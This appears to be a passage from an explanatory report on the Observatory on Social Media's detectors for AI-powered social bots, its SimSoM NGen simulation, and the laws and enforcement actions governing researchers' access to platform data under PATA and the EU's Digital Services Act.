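Even with an AUC of 0.989, a detector would wrongly flag many people if bots were rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts were bots, a detector that caught 95% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of humans, rates roughly in line with that AUC, would flag 950 bots and 4,950 humans. About five out of six flagged accounts would belong to people. The researchers say that nobody should use the models to ban accounts automatically.

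A more careful bot operator would also be harder to catch. For the XLM-RoBERTa detector, the AUC fell from 0.978 on text by the small model to 0.961 on text by the large one, and from 0.986 to 0.953 when the model had been given the user's similar threads. Very short messages were also harder to classify, and no detector had an AUC above 0.733 for Chinese. Today's best models are much more capable than the two the team used, and the researchers expect detectors to need regular retraining on newer ones.

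The fox8 bots make an easy test for 2026, because they date from ChatGPT's early months and revealed themselves as bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that detectors which do well on this test may struggle with more advanced bots. The paper also includes no test on Bluesky posts, so its accuracy figures may not carry over to Botometer Blue. A better test would require the kind of open-ended search that turned up fox8, which researchers can do on Bluesky but would have to pay for on X.

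### Checking three accounts

Suppose a journalist wants to check three suspicious accounts: one created on X in 2024, one created on X in 2020, and one on Bluesky. The original Botometer would have checked both X accounts the same way, by reading their latest posts. The current versions give very different results.

| Account | Botometer X | New score from data the user supplies | Botometer Blue |
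|---|---|---|---|
| X, created in 2024 | Nothing, because the archive is older than the account | Possibly a current score from the profile | Nothing |
| X, created in 2020 | Probably a score from 2023 or earlier | Possibly a current score from the profile | Nothing |
| Bluesky | Nothing | Not designed for it | Current bot score and slop score |

If the 2020 account has a stored score of 0.2, its profile looked fairly human at the time, but the journalist learns nothing about what it has posted since. The account may have no stored score if it never appeared in the observatory's data. For the 2024 account, the only option is to buy its profile data and try the Botometer Pro API. That score would ignore the text of the posts, which is where signs of an AI-powered bot are most likely to appear.

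The journalist can get a free, current check of both the profile and the writing only for the Bluesky account. Bots are now easiest to detect on Bluesky, the smaller platform. Someone worried about a new account on X has little information to judge it by.

### Simulating a platform

SimSoM NGen, which the observatory also announced in October 2026, avoids the access problem by simulating users. It is an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated people each follow rules about what they see and share. The observatory developed it with the University of Zurich and the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland. The software is free, but the first version requires technical skill. OSoMe plans a simpler web interface.

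A simulation lets a researcher change one thing and keep everything else the same. In the vaccine study, Pierri and colleagues showed that misinformation and hesitancy rose together, but they couldn't rerun 2021 without the misinformation. A researcher can simulate the same population with and without bots, or with two ranking algorithms, and see how far false posts spread without showing them to real people.

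The simulation's results depend on how well its rules match real behavior. If the simulated users repost twice as readily as real people do, the model will probably exaggerate how far a false story travels. Researchers therefore need real data to set figures such as how often people repost and how many accounts they follow. The Observatory on Social Media was already planning such "empirically-calibrated parameters" for the earlier version, SimSoM, in its 2022–2023 report. Bluesky data and the old Twitter archive can help with this, but neither shows how X ranks posts now. A simulation can suggest what a policy might do on a platform like X, but researchers would still need data from X to find out whether the policy had that effect.

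### What survived the 2023 warning

In 2023, the observatory warned that it would have to shut down its tools or charge for them. The warning was right about tools that read live Twitter data, such as the original Botometer, but too pessimistic overall, because the observatory has kept some tools running in reduced form and built others that never needed Twitter. Botometer X still has a free option, although API users must choose a plan, and the free plan is meant for testing.

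The observatory also lost funding in 2024–2025, when funders discontinued two of its grants. In OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), its executive director, Caitlin Watkins, wrote of growing barriers to data and a difficult funding environment.

Fakey, the news literacy game, was affected less than most of the observatory's tools because it needs articles but no access to anyone's account. In the October 2026 redesign, the observatory made the game's feed look more modern and began taking questionable articles straight from publishers' RSS feeds, which list a site's new articles for any program to read. Players can now share their results on Bluesky.

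## What access rules has Menczer argued for, and where do they stand?

Menczer wants governments to require platforms to share data with researchers. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs*, an article for The Conversation in February 2026, he called such regulation "a first step" against networks of AI-run accounts that pose as ordinary people. His team had caught the fox8 botnet only because its operators were careless. A better-run swarm would vary its posts so that each account looked human. Even then, accounts that share a goal often show unusual patterns in their timing, connections and narratives, but researchers no longer have the platform data they need to detect those patterns.

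Menczer also wanted platforms to look for such patterns themselves, label AI-generated content and stop paying people for fake engagement. He did not name a bill, specify what data researchers should get or say whether they should pay for it.

Menczer made different proposals in *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, an article he wrote before the 2024 US election. He asked platforms for more moderation, such as making it harder to create fake accounts. He also proposed regulating the spread of AI-generated content. For example, a platform could make people prove that a post was accurate, or show where it came from, before it reached a large audience. He mentioned the difficulty of collecting data but didn't ask for a law on access.

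### The two open letters

The Observatory on Social Media signed two open letters in 2023 opposing Twitter's decision to end free API access. Both came from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, then a new group of academics, journalists and civil society organizations. More than 83 organizations and 450 individuals backed the first letter in February, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. The signatories asked Twitter to keep its APIs easily accessible to journalists, academics and civil society. They also asked policymakers to "require reliable public-purpose data access for all", according to the text reprinted by the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR, 2023).

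The second letter, from 3 April, responded to Twitter's new prices. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) includes the full text. The coalition had surveyed researchers, who listed more than 250 projects that the change would put at risk. At least 76 long-term efforts would end, including dashboards and software that other people relied on. These figures come from researchers with a stake in the outcome, but the coalition's price comparison is easier to check. Even Twitter's top tier, at $210,000 a month, would have supplied 80% fewer tweets than the old 10% stream.

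The coalition cited Botometer and Hoaxy as examples of what free access had made possible. Kai-Cheng Yang of Botometer signed the letter as a member of the committee that helped affected researchers.

Neither letter mentions PATA or the DSA. Menczer did comment on both in a September 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). He and five colleagues wrote that the two laws "could empower researchers to conduct independent audits" if properly enforced. The letter offers qualified support for what the laws might achieve but does not ask Congress to pass PATA.

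### Facebook's unreported changes

The *Science* letter also contains Menczer's strongest case for independent access, which concerns a study whose authors had much better access than most researchers get.

Academics and Meta researchers worked together on a set of studies of the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. In one study, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a feed that showed the newest posts first. A control group kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm.

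The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The wider project also found that changing important parts of the algorithms did not sway participants' political attitudes, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Guess and colleagues concluded that the algorithms "may not be the root cause" of phenomena such as polarization.

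However, Meta changed the usual algorithm during the experiment. It made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud, partly by making news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a different Meta dataset, which recorded how often people viewed links on Facebook. They classified more than a thousand news sources using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was around 24% lower. Courthouse News reported this as a cut of at least 24% in views of misinformation, but the researchers measured a share of news views, not the total number.

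The period of lower exposure covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If Meta's changes reduced the share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, then by a rough calculation, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's without the changes, instead of 41% lower.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the timing of the drop doesn't prove that Meta's changes caused all of it, and a surge in false election stories may have hidden part of the effect. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers couldn't tell from this caveat that the ranking system had changed partway through the study.

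In an editorial published alongside the letter, *Science* said that Meta's emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Guess and colleagues registered their plan before the experiment, which makes it harder for researchers to adjust a study to suit the results, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Menczer and his co-authors warned that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it, though they did not accuse Meta of this. Their own check depended on Meta, which had supplied the link data and had not updated it since 2022.

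### How PATA would work

Platforms have few legal obligations to share data and may have stronger business reasons not to, according to *EU and US legislation seek to open up digital platform data*, a policy article in *Science*. PATA would create such an obligation in the United States for platforms with at least 50 million unique monthly US users in most months. Bluesky had fewer users than that worldwide in September 2025.

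A researcher at a US university or nonprofit would first propose a noncommercial project in the public interest. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, would run the approval process with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The platform would have to provide the data for an approved project, under privacy and security rules that the FTC would write. It could appeal or explain why it couldn't comply. The FTC could act against violations, and platforms that followed the safeguards would get legal protection.

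Researchers could request only data that was necessary and proportionate for their project. They could not get private messages, biometric data or precise locations, according to *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA. The observatory's vaccine study might still have qualified, because it needed to locate Twitter users only by state or county.

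PATA would also help people who had no approved project. Platforms would have to keep a public repository of posts seen by at least 10,000 users or published by accounts with at least 25,000 followers. The repository could cover many of the accounts that the observatory's Top FIBers dashboard used to rank, but it would miss a botnet of small accounts whose posts each reached few people. Journalists and researchers could collect other public posts themselves, and the act would shield them from platform lawsuits if they took reasonable steps to protect privacy.

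Platforms would have to publish information about their ranking algorithms at least every six months. A platform might still leave out temporary changes, like the 63 Facebook made in 2020, unless the rules explicitly covered them.

PATA began as a draft in 2021, and senators introduced it in 2022. In May 2023 its sponsor, the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons, offered it as an amendment to the STOP CSAM Act, a child safety bill, but withdrew it. He reintroduced PATA the following month with six cosponsors from both parties. Perrino (2023), in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, notes that the new version dropped a severe penalty. Under the earlier version, platforms that refused approved requests would have lost the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields them from most liability for what their users post.

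The current bill, S.3292, has two cosponsors, both Republicans. Bill Cassidy signed on in December 2025 and David McCormick in January 2026. PRIA lists the bill as introduced, with no recorded votes. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's DSA already requires access to data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The designation covers services that reach about 45 million people, or 10% of the EU population, each month. X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are on the list, and the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

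Researchers can request data under two paragraphs of the article.

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Public, such as posts that anyone can see | Non-public, such as who saw a post or how a company tested a new feature |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at universities and other research organizations |
| Who handles the application | The platform | National regulators |

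The Commission adopted the more detailed rules that paragraph 4 needed as a delegated act in July 2025, and they took effect that October. Applicants under this paragraph must show that they are free of commercial interests and cannot get the data elsewhere. They also need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and security that meets international standards. A team that wants to compare several platforms must apply separately for each one.

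The regulator in the researchers' own country can help prepare and assess the application, but the regulator in the platform's home country makes the decision. For most of the platforms, that country is Ireland. An approved applicant becomes a vetted researcher, and the regulator then asks the platform for the data.

Applicants for platform data don't have to be in the EU, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. A team in Indiana can therefore qualify, but its research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The observatory could propose a study of bots that target German voters, even if the operators were in the United States. A repeat of its study of vaccine hesitancy in US counties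 would not qualify.

The rule also makes it hard to bring back the original Botometer under Article 40. Approved researchers can use the data only to study risks in the EU, but Botometer scored any account for any visitor.

Exploratory research may also be difficult, because the DSA, like PATA, limits requests to data that is necessary and proportionate for the research. When Yang and Menczer began the search that led them to fox8, they could not have known which accounts they would need to study. A strict regulator or platform might call such a search too broad. In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue for a broad reading of the access rules.

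### Objections to mandatory access

Platforms objected to the EU rules on privacy grounds, arguing that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data. That is a good reply for public posts, which X sells to developers.

That reply is weaker for non-public data. A list of every post someone has viewed could reveal their health problems or politics, even with their name removed. Researchers have misused platform data before. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected it through a personality quiz. The security requirements in the DSA and the exclusions in PATA reduce this risk but can't remove it.

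Companies can also argue that sharing data would expose trade secrets or help spammers get around their defenses. The DSA gives a platform 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request on these grounds, but it must suggest another way to provide suitable data. This seems a reasonable compromise for details of a ranking algorithm. The objection is weak against requests under paragraph 12, because public posts are hardly trade secrets.

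In the United States, the free speech objection may be the hardest to overcome. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

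PATA's supporters could reply that giving researchers existing records is different from making a company state its views on controversial speech. The bill also doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove. Its requirement to publish moderation statistics looks more vulnerable, because a platform may have to define violations in each category before it can count them.

### What researchers have received so far

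*Post-Post-API Age* (2025) examined access under the DSA through a survey and in-depth interviews with 19 researchers. It found significant problems, including complicated applications, trouble obtaining login credentials and APIs that were hard to use. These problems show how a platform that formally offers access may still leave researchers without usable data, though 19 interviews are too few to show how often each problem occurs.

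In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) compared X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta and also found a growing gap between what the law requires and what the platforms provide. The companies interpret their duties differently and disagree with researchers about which data counts as public. Applications for public data vary widely between platforms, and some companies are slow to answer questions.

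Part of the problem is that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). Annabell argues that companies take advantage of this by offering ready-made, anonymized totals. Such totals would be of little use for finding a botnet, because researchers need to see which accounts interact with each other.

Regulators had not approved any request for non-public data by mid-September 2026, more than ten months after the rules took effect, according to Bruns. They examine applications closely and question researchers over several rounds before considering approval. Some delay is understandable for a new system that handles sensitive data. As a result, though, nobody had yet used paragraph 4 to get the kind of internal records that could have revealed Facebook's changes in 2020.

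### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. It can open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and then make a final decision. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to legally binding changes.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in the first final decision against any company under the DSA. One of the three violations was failing to give researchers access to public data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public posts themselves, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two violations concerned misleading blue checkmarks and X's advertising database.

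The European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025. It said that both companies' procedures for requesting public data might be too burdensome and often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Preliminary findings carry no fine, and the companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

The October findings against Meta also covered how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments on those two issues binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The commitments, which Meta has four months to carry out, do not cover researchers' access to data. Three days later the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Meta, but these concern scam advertisements, according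 to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).
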